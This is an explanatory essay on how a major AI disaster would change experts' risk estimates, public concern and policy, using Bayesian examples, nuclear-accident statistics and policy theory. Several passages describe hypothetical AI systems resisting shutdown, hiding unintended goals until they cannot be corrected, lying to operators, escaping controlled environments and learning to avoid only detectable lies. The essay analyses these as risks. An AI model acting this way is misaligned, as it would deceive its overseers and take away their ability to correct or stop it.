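# How a major AI disaster would change risk estimates and public attention to AI safety

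## Two opposite effects of an AI disaster

An AI disaster is an event in which AI is a main cause of many deaths or very large damage, but from which humanity recovers. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. AI safety researchers disagree about how a disaster should change estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe. A disaster would be evidence that AI is more dangerous than many people had believed. It could also bring attention, money and laws that make a later catastrophe less likely.

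In August 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people predict, published *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), a search for the events that would most change informed people's minds about AI. The researchers asked experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and how likely it would be if certain things happened first. The experts nearly doubled their estimate when asked to suppose that one kind of "warning shot" had happened by 2030. A reader who commented on the institute's announcement found this odd. The reader accepted that a warning shot probably means AI is more dangerous, but thought it could also galvanise AI companies, policymakers and the public, perhaps enough to reduce the overall risk of extinction.

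Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each question, and that this warning shot involved AI systems shutting people out of things like bank accounts and elections, not deaths or damage. They also pointed to another of their projects, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Its worried participants, many of them the same people, gave a lower probability of catastrophe when asked to suppose that AI had already killed large numbers of people or done great damage. Small samples and differently worded events may explain part of the puzzle. The rest comes from confusing two questions that both sound like "what would a warning shot do to the risk?"

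### How "warning shot" came into use

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's first use in AI safety writing to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). That may be right for writing about AI, but the phrase appeared earlier in writing about global catastrophes. In August 2015, Nick Beckstead used it in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, which concerned the priorities of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He was discussing events, possibly caused by AI, that kill hundreds of millions of people without ending the species. He reported an argument he had heard in conversation that, if civilisation survives such an event, it may serve as a warning shot and lead society to prepare better for one that could kill everybody. Beckstead thanks Christiano among the people who reviewed his draft.

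Beckstead found the argument weak, mainly because he thought people learn narrow lessons from disasters. He observed that campaigners for better pandemic defences often cite the 1918 influenza, but that it did much less to alert people to the danger of nuclear weapons. He thought a catastrophe on that scale would do a great deal of harm in return for making people more willing to prepare for a larger one of the same type.

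Christiano used the phrase "warning shot" in passing and did not define it. He imagined a world in which AI systems run companies and police forces, and occasionally fail badly. For example, an automated corporation might take the money and run, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources to defend itself against being switched off. People understand the danger in general terms, but they find its size hard to estimate and the remedies expensive, so they may not manage a response "until we have a clear warning shot". He added that if engineers do well at stopping small failures early, medium-sized ones may never happen, and the next failure after the small ones could be one that humanity cannot reverse.

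Earlier writers mostly expected no warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* attributes that view especially to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the field's founders. In this view, the evidence would arrive too late to act on, so all useful work had to be done beforehand. The essay argues that this assumption looks weaker now, because AI abilities have turned out to be uneven and progress may be more gradual than those writers expected.

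As more people used the term, its meaning split. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, defined a warning shot as an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed existential risk from AI. One commenter called this a high bar and doubted that COVID-19 would meet it for pandemics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets a stricter test, calling a warning shot "convincing" only if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development after it. *Warning shot*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires an actual global catastrophe and suggests "warning sign" for anything milder that raises concern. AISafety.info records both a broad and a narrow use of the term. If an AI system tries to break out of its safeguards and its operators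 catch it before it does any harm, that is a warning shot only in the broad sense.

The essayist Gwern prefers nearly the opposite of the narrow sense of "warning shot". In a passage quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, he argues that nothing bad happens in a true warning shot, so an event that kills people is simply a shot. He also calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people tend to use the term for whatever event would convince them.

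That complaint applies especially to the wiki entry, which defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that "indirectly reduces existential risk by increasing concern". This definition makes it impossible to ask whether warning shots reduce the risk, because an event that doesn't reduce it isn't a warning shot. It is safer to define the event separately from its effects. "AI disaster" can refer to the event, however people react to it, and "warning shot" to any event short of existential catastrophe that makes people take the larger danger much more seriously, whether or not anyone died. An alarming laboratory result could then count as a warning shot, and a disaster might not.

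McCaslin and colleagues used the label "warning shot" differently again. In their question for 2030, a warning shot has happened if AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Their second question, for 2050, is whether developers will have to try to disable an AI, at a cost above $5 million, after it has hoarded resources, manipulated people or shown other power-seeking behaviour. Neither event has to involve a death, public attention or government action, so an expert could imagine either one happening without concern about AI rising afterward.

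Their definition of "extinction" is also narrower than existential catastrophe. It means that the world population falls below 5,000 at some time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause, so it excludes a permanent collapse with more survivors.

### Risk, estimates and public concern

A disaster could change the true risk, experts' estimates of it, or the public's perception of it, and these don't necessarily change together. The true risk is the chance of existential catastrophe given how AI systems, their makers and governments really are, whether or not anyone knows it. Expert estimates are informed people's attempts to quantify that chance. Perceived risk is how dangerous a group of people believes AI to be, whether or not they state a probability. Attention, the share of public and official time that the subject gets, accompanies perceived risk but can fade while the belief stays.

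Suppose a disaster comes from a flaw that AI systems have had for years. Experts who had not known about the flaw would raise their risk estimates. Their new estimates would be more accurate, even though the true risk had not changed.

Public concern can rise without such a discovery. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions under which an event would prompt restraint. The first is surprise, because people don't change their beliefs when they observe something they had fully predicted. An expert who has long expected AI systems to cause a deadly accident learns little when one happens, but a voter who had never considered the possibility may learn a great deal. Another condition in the paper is attribution, which means that the public and officials accept that AI caused the event, whether or not it did. If people wrongly blame AI for a disaster, perceived risk may rise even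 though the event is no evidence about AI, and the laws that follow may still change the true risk.

Perceived risk can also fall as evidence of danger grows. Gwern writes that after a near miss, some people conclude that they narrowly escaped, while others conclude that the danger was overblown because nothing bad happened. His example is the Cold War, when many nuclear attacks were nearly launched, which people can take as proof that nobody was ever going to launch one. He thinks people responded in much the same way to threats from Sydney, an early chatbot persona of Microsoft's Bing. They found the threats funny, and Microsoft patched the behaviour as a minor bug.

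Public alarm does not reduce the actual risk by itself. The risk falls only if people act differently, such as by testing systems more carefully, delaying a release or passing an effective law, and public concern is at most one cause of those actions.

### What a conditional estimate contains

The evidence effect of an AI disaster is the change in a risk estimate that comes from what the disaster reveals about the technology and its makers, and it leaves the actual risk unchanged. The response effect is the change in the actual risk that comes from what people do because of the disaster. This effect can raise the risk as well as lower it, since a government may respond with a bad law or a race to build stronger systems.

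A heart attack can have the same two effects. A man of fifty survives a mild one and quits smoking. His doctor now thinks he is more likely to die within ten years than she did last month, because the attack revealed the state of his arteries. His risk is still lower than if he had kept smoking. The doctor's higher estimate is not evidence that quitting is dangerous, and the benefit of quitting does not make the heart attack a good sign.

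The experts in 2024 gave conditional estimates. A conditional estimate is the probability someone gives to an outcome, assuming a stated event has happened. It reflects both what the event would indicate and what it would cause. McCaslin and colleagues say in a footnote that the links between events in their study could be causal but did not have to be, and that the interviewers did not probe for causes. This was not a problem for their purpose, because they wanted questions whose answers would be informative about extinction, and an event can be very informative without causing anything. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes a related use for such questions. When people answer many of them about the same final outcome, the answers show which events matter most in each person's picture of the world.

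The causal effect of a disaster is the difference in later risk between two copies of the present world that start out identical, including in how dangerous their AI systems are, when the disaster strikes only one of them. A conditional estimate is not a matched comparison like this, because the futures that contain a disaster are on the whole futures in which AI was more dangerous to begin with.

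### An example with two worlds

Invented numbers show how far apart the two answers can lie. A forecaster does not know which of two worlds she lives in. She gives a probability of 30% to a dangerous world, where existential catastrophe has a 50% chance, and 70% to a safer world, where it has a 5% chance. Her overall estimate is the average of the two chances, weighted by how likely she thinks each world:

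0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 5% = 18.5%

An AI disaster has a 40% chance of happening in the dangerous world and a 10% chance in the safer one. She therefore expects a disaster with probability 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 10% = 12% + 7% = 19%. Of those 19 percentage points the dangerous world supplies 12. If a disaster happens, then, the probability that she lives in the dangerous world rises from 30% to 12/19, or about 63%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Supposing for now that nobody responds to the disaster, her new estimate of existential catastrophe is

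0.63 × 50% + 0.37 × 5% ≈ 33%

If no disaster happens, she lowers her estimates. The dangerous world accounts for only 18 of the 81 percentage points of probability that no disaster happens, so its probability drops to about 22% and her estimate of catastrophe to 15%. All of these changes are the evidence effect, because nobody has yet acted differently.

If people's response to the disaster removes 20% of the remaining risk in either world, the estimate after the disaster falls from 33% to 27%.

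| Situation | Probability of the dangerous world | Estimate of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 30% | 18.5% |
| No disaster happens | 22% | 15% |
| Disaster, no response | 63% | 33% |
| Disaster, response removes 20% of the remaining risk | 63% | 27% |

Even with the response, the forecaster is far more worried than she would have been without a disaster. The response would have to remove more than 55% of the remaining risk to bring her estimate below 15%. A disaster would be good news about the long-run future only if the response passed that threshold, and only if we disregard the disaster's victims.

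The threshold is also 55% when the comparison is with the forecaster's opening estimate. If she expects people to react to a disaster, she should include that reaction in her opening estimate, which is a weighted average of what she would believe after a disaster and what she would believe after none. A disaster can therefore bring her below her opening estimate only if it also brings her below 15%, her estimate after no disaster. Comparing with the original 18.5% would put the threshold at about 45%, but that figure leaves out any response.

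To isolate the response effect, suppose the disaster is equally likely in both worlds. It then gives no evidence about which world the forecaster is in, so she keeps her probabilities for the two worlds at 30% and 70%. A response that removes 20% of the risk lowers her estimate from 18.5% to 14.8%.

The response in the original example is just as effective. It cuts the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 40% in the dangerous world and from 5% to 4% in the safer one, so the disaster makes catastrophe a fifth less likely in either world. The forecaster's estimate still rises, because she now thinks it much more probable that she lives in the dangerous world. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. She can consistently believe that a disaster would raise her estimate and that it would reduce the risk. The higher estimates from the experts who puzzled the reader in 2024 are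 therefore compatible with expecting either a useful response or none.

The size of the evidence effect depends entirely on the assumption that disasters are four times as likely in the dangerous world, which some people would dispute. Kokotajlo suspected that very few AI systems would be capable enough to frighten people yet too weak to succeed at a takeover, and that those few would probably recognize their weakness and wait. The most dangerous AI might then cause the fewest visible disasters. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that a disaster has a 10% chance in the dangerous world and a 40% chance in the safer one, the forecaster's estimate falls to about 9% after a disaster that prompts no response, and rises to about 23% if no disaster occurs. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post expected many more visible incidents, such as AI employees embezzling and AI assistants threatening their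 users. If that is right, the original probabilities are closer to correct.

Christiano's point about small failures also affects how reassuring years without a disaster should be. If engineers learn to prevent ordinary accidents without solving the deeper problem, disasters will become rare whether the underlying risk is high or low, so their absence will be only weak evidence that the risk is low.

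The example optimistically assumes that the same measures work equally well in both worlds. The dangerous world may be dangerous because its problems resist the usual remedies. If the response removes a fifth of the risk in the safer world and none in the dangerous one, it lowers the estimate after a disaster only from 33.4% to 33.1%.

The arithmetic also omits the damage that a disaster does. Beckstead's chief worry about catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people was that they might wreck the scientific and political institutions that a good response depends on. He thought misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people and with the wrong goals, would be significantly more dangerous if less thoughtful scientists built it in a violent world under an authoritarian government. Most AI disasters that people discuss are far smaller, and their damage matters less than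 the evidence they provide and the response they prompt.

Writers on AI risk disagree about which effect would be larger. Some believe a disaster would show that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, so estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe should rise and stay higher. Others believe the response would matter more, because a disaster would lead to precautions that nobody could get adopted before it, leaving the world safer than it would otherwise have been. Still others expect a disaster to change little or to provoke the wrong response, as people argue over its cause, fix only the narrow fault, or speed up AI development in the name of defence.

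## The view that a disaster would show AI to be more dangerous

An AI disaster requires an AI system that can cause many deaths or enormous damage, or help people do so, a company or government that chooses to run it, and safeguards that fail. Before a disaster, people can dispute whether any of this would happen. A sceptic may think AI systems are too limited to do much harm, and a developer may believe its safeguards work. After a disaster, both positions are harder to defend, and an existential catastrophe would probably involve the same failures on a larger scale.

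The developer's decision to release the system may be the most worrying part of a disaster. Engineers can repair a faulty safeguard, but the managers who approved the last release will often approve the next one, under the same commercial pressure. Either they knew about the danger and are willing to risk other people's lives, or they didn't know because their tests miss dangerous things. Both would be reasons to expect more danger from the systems they build next.

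People who distrust long theoretical arguments have the most to learn from a disaster. The usual argument for existential risk from AI has many steps: AI systems become very capable, some acquire goals nobody intended, they hide those goals, and they eventually act on them successfully. Someone who thinks such arguments usually contain an error can reasonably give this one little weight. A disaster could let that person observe one or two of the steps directly.

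### How much one accident should move an estimate

For nuclear power, researchers have calculated how much a single accident should change the estimated risk. Engineers estimate that risk by listing the sequences of faults that could melt a reactor's core and assigning each fault a probability. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, gives their results as one meltdown per 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). After Fukushima, where three reactors melted down in March 2011, he counted 11 meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 1,300. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a stricter count and still finds three to five events where the engineers' figures implied about one.

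Bad luck could explain part of the gap, but Fukushima also exposed specific mistakes. A Japanese research institute had put the yearly chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at the site below 2 in 100,000. Six such earthquakes since the year 869 imply a yearly rate of about 5 in 1,000. Safety studies generally assumed that a plant would get its electricity back within 24 hours, but Fukushima went without it for 11 days.

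Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, calculated how far the accident should have moved the estimate. Their list has nine meltdowns before 2011, and they treated Fukushima as one more. The simplest method divides accidents by experience. Their figures imply roughly 14,600 reactor-years before the accident and 15,000 after it:

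Before: 9 / 14,600 ≈ 0.00062 meltdowns per reactor-year

After: 10 / 15,000 ≈ 0.00067 meltdowns per reactor-year

The worst nuclear accident in 25 years raised the estimated rate by only about 8%, because it added one meltdown to a list of nine. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately would make the increase about 30%.

A second method adds the engineers' calculations to the record by counting an estimate of one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years as one imaginary accident in 10,000 imaginary reactor-years. With these included, the rate rises from 10/24,600 to 11/25,000, again by 8%.

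The same formula gives a very different answer for a technology with no disasters on record. If reactors had run for 14,600 years without a meltdown, the estimate would have been 1/24,600, and a first meltdown would have nearly doubled it, to 2/25,000. The size of the jump depends on how firmly people held the earlier estimate. Counting the engineers' figure as ten imaginary accidents in 100,000 reactor-years would give it ten times the weight, and a first meltdown would then raise the estimate by only about 10%. A first AI disaster should therefore move someone with a weakly held estimate much more than someone confident in a theory, whether the theory is reassuring or alarming.

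Both methods treat a reactor from 1960 as equivalent to one from 2010. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque thought this unrealistic and tried two models that allow for change. One assumes a steady trend, and its best fit is a rate that falls by about 11% a year. The other, a Poisson exponentially weighted moving average, gives more weight to recent years. Its best fit reduced the weight of old evidence by nearly a fifth each year, so a meltdown ten years ago counted about 13% as much as a new one.

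| Model | Estimate before Fukushima | Estimate after Fukushima | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 per 1,600 reactor-years | 1 per 1,500 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, with engineers' estimate | 1 per 2,500 | 1 per 2,300 | up 8% |
| Steadily falling rate | 1 per 103,000 | 1 per 31,000 | 3.3 times higher |
| Recent years weighted more | 1 per 23,000 | 1 per 510 | 44 times higher |

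The paper's abstract describes the last result as a tenfold increase, but its table gives 44. The version published in *Safety Science*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014), extended the data to 2012 and also found a larger increase with the weighted model than with the simpler ones.

The 44-fold figure is hard to accept as a forecast. One meltdown per 510 reactor-years, across the 433 reactors then operating, would mean 0.85 meltdowns a year, but the world had seen only ten since 1955. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque still defend a large increase because of what the accident revealed. The plant's operator and a regulator under the industry's influence had both ignored evidence, available since the 1980s, of tsunamis higher than 10 metres. Other plants probably stood on hazardous sites under weak regulators too.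 None of those plants became more dangerous in March 2011, so the increase is purely an evidence effect.

How far an AI disaster should move a risk estimate depends on the same judgement about which past experience still applies. Reactors run for decades, which is one of Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's reasons for expecting accidents in nearby years to be related. Developers replace AI models much faster, so a disaster might be weak evidence about the models in use five years later, but good evidence about the companies, training methods and regulators that are still around. Some nuclear experts argue that accident statistics are meaningless because the industry changes after every accident. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, reply that insurers have the same problem with every client that learns from its losses, and still find stable patterns.

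A study of 174 nuclear accidents found that Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage since 1946. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the cost of a typical accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the most extreme accidents became more extreme. Researchers could likewise have a good estimate of how often AI accidents happen and still have a very poor estimate of how bad the worst one will be.

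### Who would learn most

Bayes' rule also shows why the same disaster should affect people differently. Lévêque illustrates the rule with a medical test. One patient in a hundred has cancer, and an X-ray is positive for 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without it. A patient with a positive X-ray therefore has a 7.5% chance of having cancer, but most of the American doctors and medical students who tried the problem said 70% to 80%.

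Suppose a disaster is eight times as likely if developers cannot control their most capable AI systems than if they can. After a disaster, a sceptic who had given the hypothesis that they cannot a 1% chance should raise it to 7.5%, and would be much more worried but still fairly confident that it is false. Someone who started at 30% should move to 77%. A pessimist at 90% should move to almost 99%, which would hardly change what they do.

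These figures assume that a disaster is much more likely if the hypothesis is true, so they don't apply to someone who expected a disaster either way. If a forecaster thinks a disaster has a 95% chance when developers lack control and a 90% chance when they have it, seeing one raises her probability that they lack control from 30% to only 31%. She need not be a pessimist, since she might think of AI as being like cars, which kill many people every year but don't threaten human survival. She could still learn from the details, for instance if the disaster came ten years earlier than she expected or if the developer had hidden test results.

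### Accidents as a property of the system

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) argued that major accidents are almost inevitable in some technologies, although people often blame them on bad luck or a careless operator. He developed the theory after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the theory's two conditions. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects the others, leaving operators no time to intervene. When a system has both properties, small faults that would be harmless separately can combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, though they may still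 be rare.

Extra safety equipment can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic.

If he is right, an AI disaster at one company is evidence about every company that runs similar systems, including the careful ones. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. They judged AI models complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few products connected one model to another. They did not expect deaths on any scale soon, but they expected coupling to become tighter. Companies have since given language models control of many other programs.

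Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some complex and dangerous operations have very few accidents. Their examples include two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighting teams. They credit leaders who give safety the same priority as performance, a strong culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and backup systems. On this view, an AI disaster would mainly be evidence about how one organisation was run, and a better-run organisation might have avoided it.

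Dulac and colleagues don't think these examples refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", but AI developers cannot say that about large neural networks. *High reliability organizations* (2019) leaves open whether the high-reliability ideal is "more chimera than reality".

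Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considers is backup systems. Engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify a design instead. One small example, from Bianchi and colleagues, is a screen that asks the driver to confirm each operation in a car that takes orders from a language model. An AI disaster might therefore show that designers had chosen speed over a looser and safer design, without showing that disasters were unavoidable. Their competitors would still be tempted to make the same choice.

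### What each kind of disaster would reveal

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to develop a pathogen that kills 50,000 people. The attack would show that AI can give dangerous help and that the developer's safeguards could not stop determined people from getting it. Estimates of the risk of an even deadlier engineered pandemic should then rise considerably. But the attack would provide very little evidence about whether AI systems pursue goals of their own, because the model did what its users asked when it should have refused.

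A software failure has different lessons, because hidden goals don't explain it. An AI system that manages an electricity grid might meet weather unlike anything in its training data, misjudge demand and cut power to hospitals for a week. Bianchi and colleagues mention a much smaller real case, in which an automated system in India denied food rations to a man who then starved. Failures like these show that AI systems are unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, and that institutions hand important decisions to them anyway.

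The institutional lesson still matters for existential risk, because a society that gives vital functions to systems it doesn't understand would be poorly placed if one of them did turn out to have dangerous goals. Dulac and colleagues also warn against confusing reliability with safety, since an accident can happen while every part works as its designers intended. An AI system could therefore cause a week without power by perfectly meeting a badly chosen target.

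An AI system acting against its instructions would be the most direct evidence about loss of control, but investigators would still have to establish why it did so. If it broke a rule to finish an assigned task, the cause may only be careless training, which developers might be able to correct. It would be much more alarming if the system had pursued a goal nobody had given it, concealed what it was doing and resumed after engineers retrained it. Concealment would be especially informative because years of apparently good conduct are weak evidence of safety if the system could hide its behaviour from its developers. Similar behaviour in other companies' models would suggest a problem with how the whole industry trains AI.

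### Why the absence of disasters is weak reassurance

Bizet and Lévêque (2016) write in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents* that each year without a reactor accident lowers the estimated risk or leaves it unchanged. Unlike a reactor, a sufficiently capable AI system with unintended goals might behave well because engineers are watching. If it recognised its own weakness, as Kokotajlo suspected, it would cooperate until its developers could no longer retrain it or shut it down. Until then, it would look the same from outside as a safe system.

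Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI systems have hidden goals of this kind. If such systems always wait, ten years without a visible blunder are equally likely whether or not the goals exist, so her estimate stays at 20%. If there is a 50% chance that at least one such system would have blundered visibly by then, her estimate falls to 11%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely a visible blunder is.

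One reason to expect blunders is that AI systems may differ in their goals and patience, and the first to act would tend to be those that most overestimated their chances. But the better developers are at stopping clumsy attempts, the more capable a system has to be to get past them, and the more likely its first visible attempt is to succeed.

A failed public attempt should surprise someone who believes that capable systems always wait, and make them less sure of that belief. It would also be strong evidence that AI systems can acquire such goals, which is the part of the theory that sceptics most doubt. But it could not show how many other, more capable systems had the same goals and were still cooperating.

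## The view that a disaster would bring the response that lowers the risk

In the example with two worlds, the response to a disaster removed a fifth of the remaining risk. That figure was only an illustration, and some people who work on AI safety hope for a much stronger response. They think companies and governments already know many ways to make AI safer but don't use them because they cost money and the danger still seems hypothetical. A disaster would make the danger harder to see that way.

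How much this could help depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose two-thirds of the chance of existential catastrophe comes from developers who skip known precautions, and one-third comes from problems that nobody knows how to solve. A response that made every developer take those precautions would remove two-thirds of the risk. That is above the 55% threshold in the earlier example, so even the forecaster's estimate would end up lower than if no disaster had happened. If the proportions were reversed, the same response would remove only a third of the risk, unless it also funded research that solved the harder problems.

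### From a disaster to new precautions

Some officials and engineers probably worry about AI today but say little because they expect their colleagues to find the worry foolish. A disaster would make the danger common knowledge, meaning that everyone would know about it and know that everyone else knew. For example, two AI companies might each be willing to delay a new model if they trusted the other to do the same. Both have read the same alarming test results, but neither can tell how seriously the other takes them. After a disaster that filled the news for weeks, each could assume the other was worried too and could more easily propose a joint delay. The agreement might still fail, since either company could gain by breaking it.

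Many people who doubt the argument for existential risk are waiting for more evidence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* attributes this partly to the gap between the harm AI does now and the harm the argument predicts. A disaster would narrow that gap.

Doing nothing would also become riskier for politicians and companies. A minister who blocks a law on AI testing today faces almost no political consequences. After a disaster, she would have to defend that decision, and she would be in serious trouble if a second one followed. Companies would face lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and customers who wanted proof of safety. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that drug companies compete hard without cutting safety to the minimum, possibly because markets, regulators and courts prevent it. A disaster could put similar pressure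 on AI developers.

Existing proposals would gain supporters who had never thought about human extinction. If an AI system cut the power to hospitals, doctors, insurers and the families of patients who died might campaign for independent tests of AI models. They would mainly want to prevent another power cut, but the tests could also help to catch a system that hides its goals.

Money and staff would probably follow a disaster. A legislature can vote for a research budget in weeks, but it takes years to train researchers and longer for them to solve anything difficult. The same response would therefore do more good after an early disaster than after a late one. Carlsmith similarly argues that early warning shots involve weaker systems, which people can control more easily, and leave more time to work on the problem.

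### Kingdon's policy windows

Governments often ignore a problem for years and then act on it within months. The best-known explanation is in the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes how Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams" that usually run separately: problems that compete for officials' attention, proposals that people inside and outside government develop, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which someone can bring the three together and get a proposal onto the agenda, and sometimes into law.

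Kingdon took the idea of separate streams from a 1972 theory of how organisations make decisions, the "garbage can model" of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. It describes organisations whose members are short of time, come and go, and have no clear goals. Under those conditions a solution can exist before the problem it ends up solving. Campaigners may spend years promoting a measure for one reason and see it adopted for another.

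Suppose a legislature has spent three years ignoring a bill on independent testing of AI models. Then an AI disaster makes the danger an urgent problem, and frightened voters give politicians a motive to act. The sponsor now presents the bill as the answer. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, who put time, energy and resources into a proposal and look for a problem to connect it to.

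A policy window opened by a disaster may not stay open long. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, which draws on a summary of Kingdon's book, a window can close when the crisis passes, a key official leaves, people believe they have fixed the problem, or they fail to settle on a single alternative.

The main objection to relying on a disaster is that, on this account, a window helps only people who already have a proposal ready. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) argues that it is too late to produce a new solution once attention has moved to a problem. This would be a particular difficulty for AI, because a law that let a government halt the training of a dangerous model would have to define which models it covered, specify who could give the order and give inspectors a way to check that the company had obeyed. If experts began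 on those questions only after a disaster, attention might move elsewhere before they agreed. A disaster could still bring a response that lowers the risk, but this would depend heavily on work that people had done beforehand.

Kingdon's account is better at explaining how a law passed than at predicting whether one will. DeLeo and his co-authors found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's work, but only 334 that applied the framework in earnest. Critics complain that researchers often use its terms to mean different things. Researchers can also easily say that a policy window was open once a law has passed, much as people tend to recognise a warning shot by its effects. Nobody can use the framework to calculate the chance that an AI disaster would lead to a strong law.

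### Birkland's comparison of disasters

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves a problem up the public and political agenda. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to test how such events affect policy. His cases included the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, and Hurricane Hugo and the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, both in 1989.

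Birkland expected a disaster that affected more people to put more pressure on elected officials, but he wrote, "I find this not to be the case," in a passage Reda quotes in *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*. An earthquake and a hurricane can do equal damage, but the earthquake creates a much stronger push to reduce the damage from the next one.

Birkland traced the difference to the people already working on each hazard. Scientists and engineers study earthquakes long before they happen and form a large, united group that presses for measures such as better building codes. Hurricanes had "no discernible advocacy coalition", so politicians took charge after the storm. They mostly handed out money for relief and rebuilding, which helped the victims but did much less to protect people from the next hurricane.

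As with earthquakes, many researchers and campaign groups are already studying the danger of AI and proposing remedies. But they are much less united than the earthquake experts were. Some want companies to test models more carefully before release, while others want all work on the most capable systems to stop. After a disaster, they could spend the first weeks arguing with one another.

Unlike an earthquake, an AI disaster would also have a company behind it. Birkland treated oil spills and nuclear accidents as events "for which blame can be assigned", and hurricanes and earthquakes as "acts of God", according to a student review of the book on MIT OpenCourseWare. Having a company to blame could make a response more likely, but the company would also have a strong reason to dispute what happened.

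Since the scale of a disaster did not predict the pressure on officials, an AI disaster would not have to be enormous to lead to useful reform. An accident that killed a few dozen people might lead to more reform than one that killed thousands, if experts had already agreed on a remedy. But Birkland studied familiar hazards whose worst outcomes a country can survive. A reform that prevents a second oil spill counts as a success even if a different kind of accident happens later. To lower existential risk from AI, a reform would have to protect against failures that might be very different from the disaster that prompted it.

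### Carlsmith on correction after failures

Carlsmith's report examines the risk from AI systems that plan, understand their situation well and seek power in ways their designers did not intend. He uses "warning shot" for a mostly harmless event, such as when operators notice and correct a fairly weak system that lies to them or tries to get out of a controlled environment. He says such events "should get us very worried", because they are evidence that the methods used to build the system do not work. He expects the same event to provide evidence of the risk and to prompt a response to it.

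Carlsmith imagines deployed AI systems that steal money or seize control of infrastructure, doing serious damage before people contain them. He expects the most serious incidents to set off what he calls corrective feedback loops. Companies might recall products and change their safety standards, and governments might pass laws and sign international agreements. A frightening enough failure could even lead to previously unthinkable worldwide bans on some automated systems.

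Carlsmith gives several examples of societies that have limited a technology despite strong reasons to use it. Nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States, and fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. Most countries have also avoided human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. These cases are good evidence that societies can restrain themselves, but weaker evidence that a disaster makes them do it wisely. The restraint on cloning did not follow a cloning disaster, and Carlsmith thinks the retreat from nuclear power may have done more harm than good.

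Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, makes a more confident version of the argument. He said in 2020 that if AI improves gradually and the danger is real, people should see signs of it well before a catastrophe. They would then presumably stop building systems that "keep failing in this horrible, confusing way", and would have time to find solutions.

Carlsmith calls this overoptimistic, and his reasons also apply to disasters. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, or they may correct the behaviour without removing its cause. For instance, developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. Incidents might also become rarer after a disaster only because more capable systems were better at avoiding detection, and the public could take the decline as proof that the response had worked.

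He also doubts that widespread knowledge of the danger would stop people from using the systems. He asks the reader to imagine genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans and can design vaccines or win elections for whoever feeds them. Many people would use them despite knowing that the chimpanzees might seize power, and those who refused would lose elections and wars to those who didn't.

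Carlsmith's real-world example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. A disaster would have both features, so the example gives more reason to doubt that scientific warnings will prompt a response than to doubt that a disaster would.

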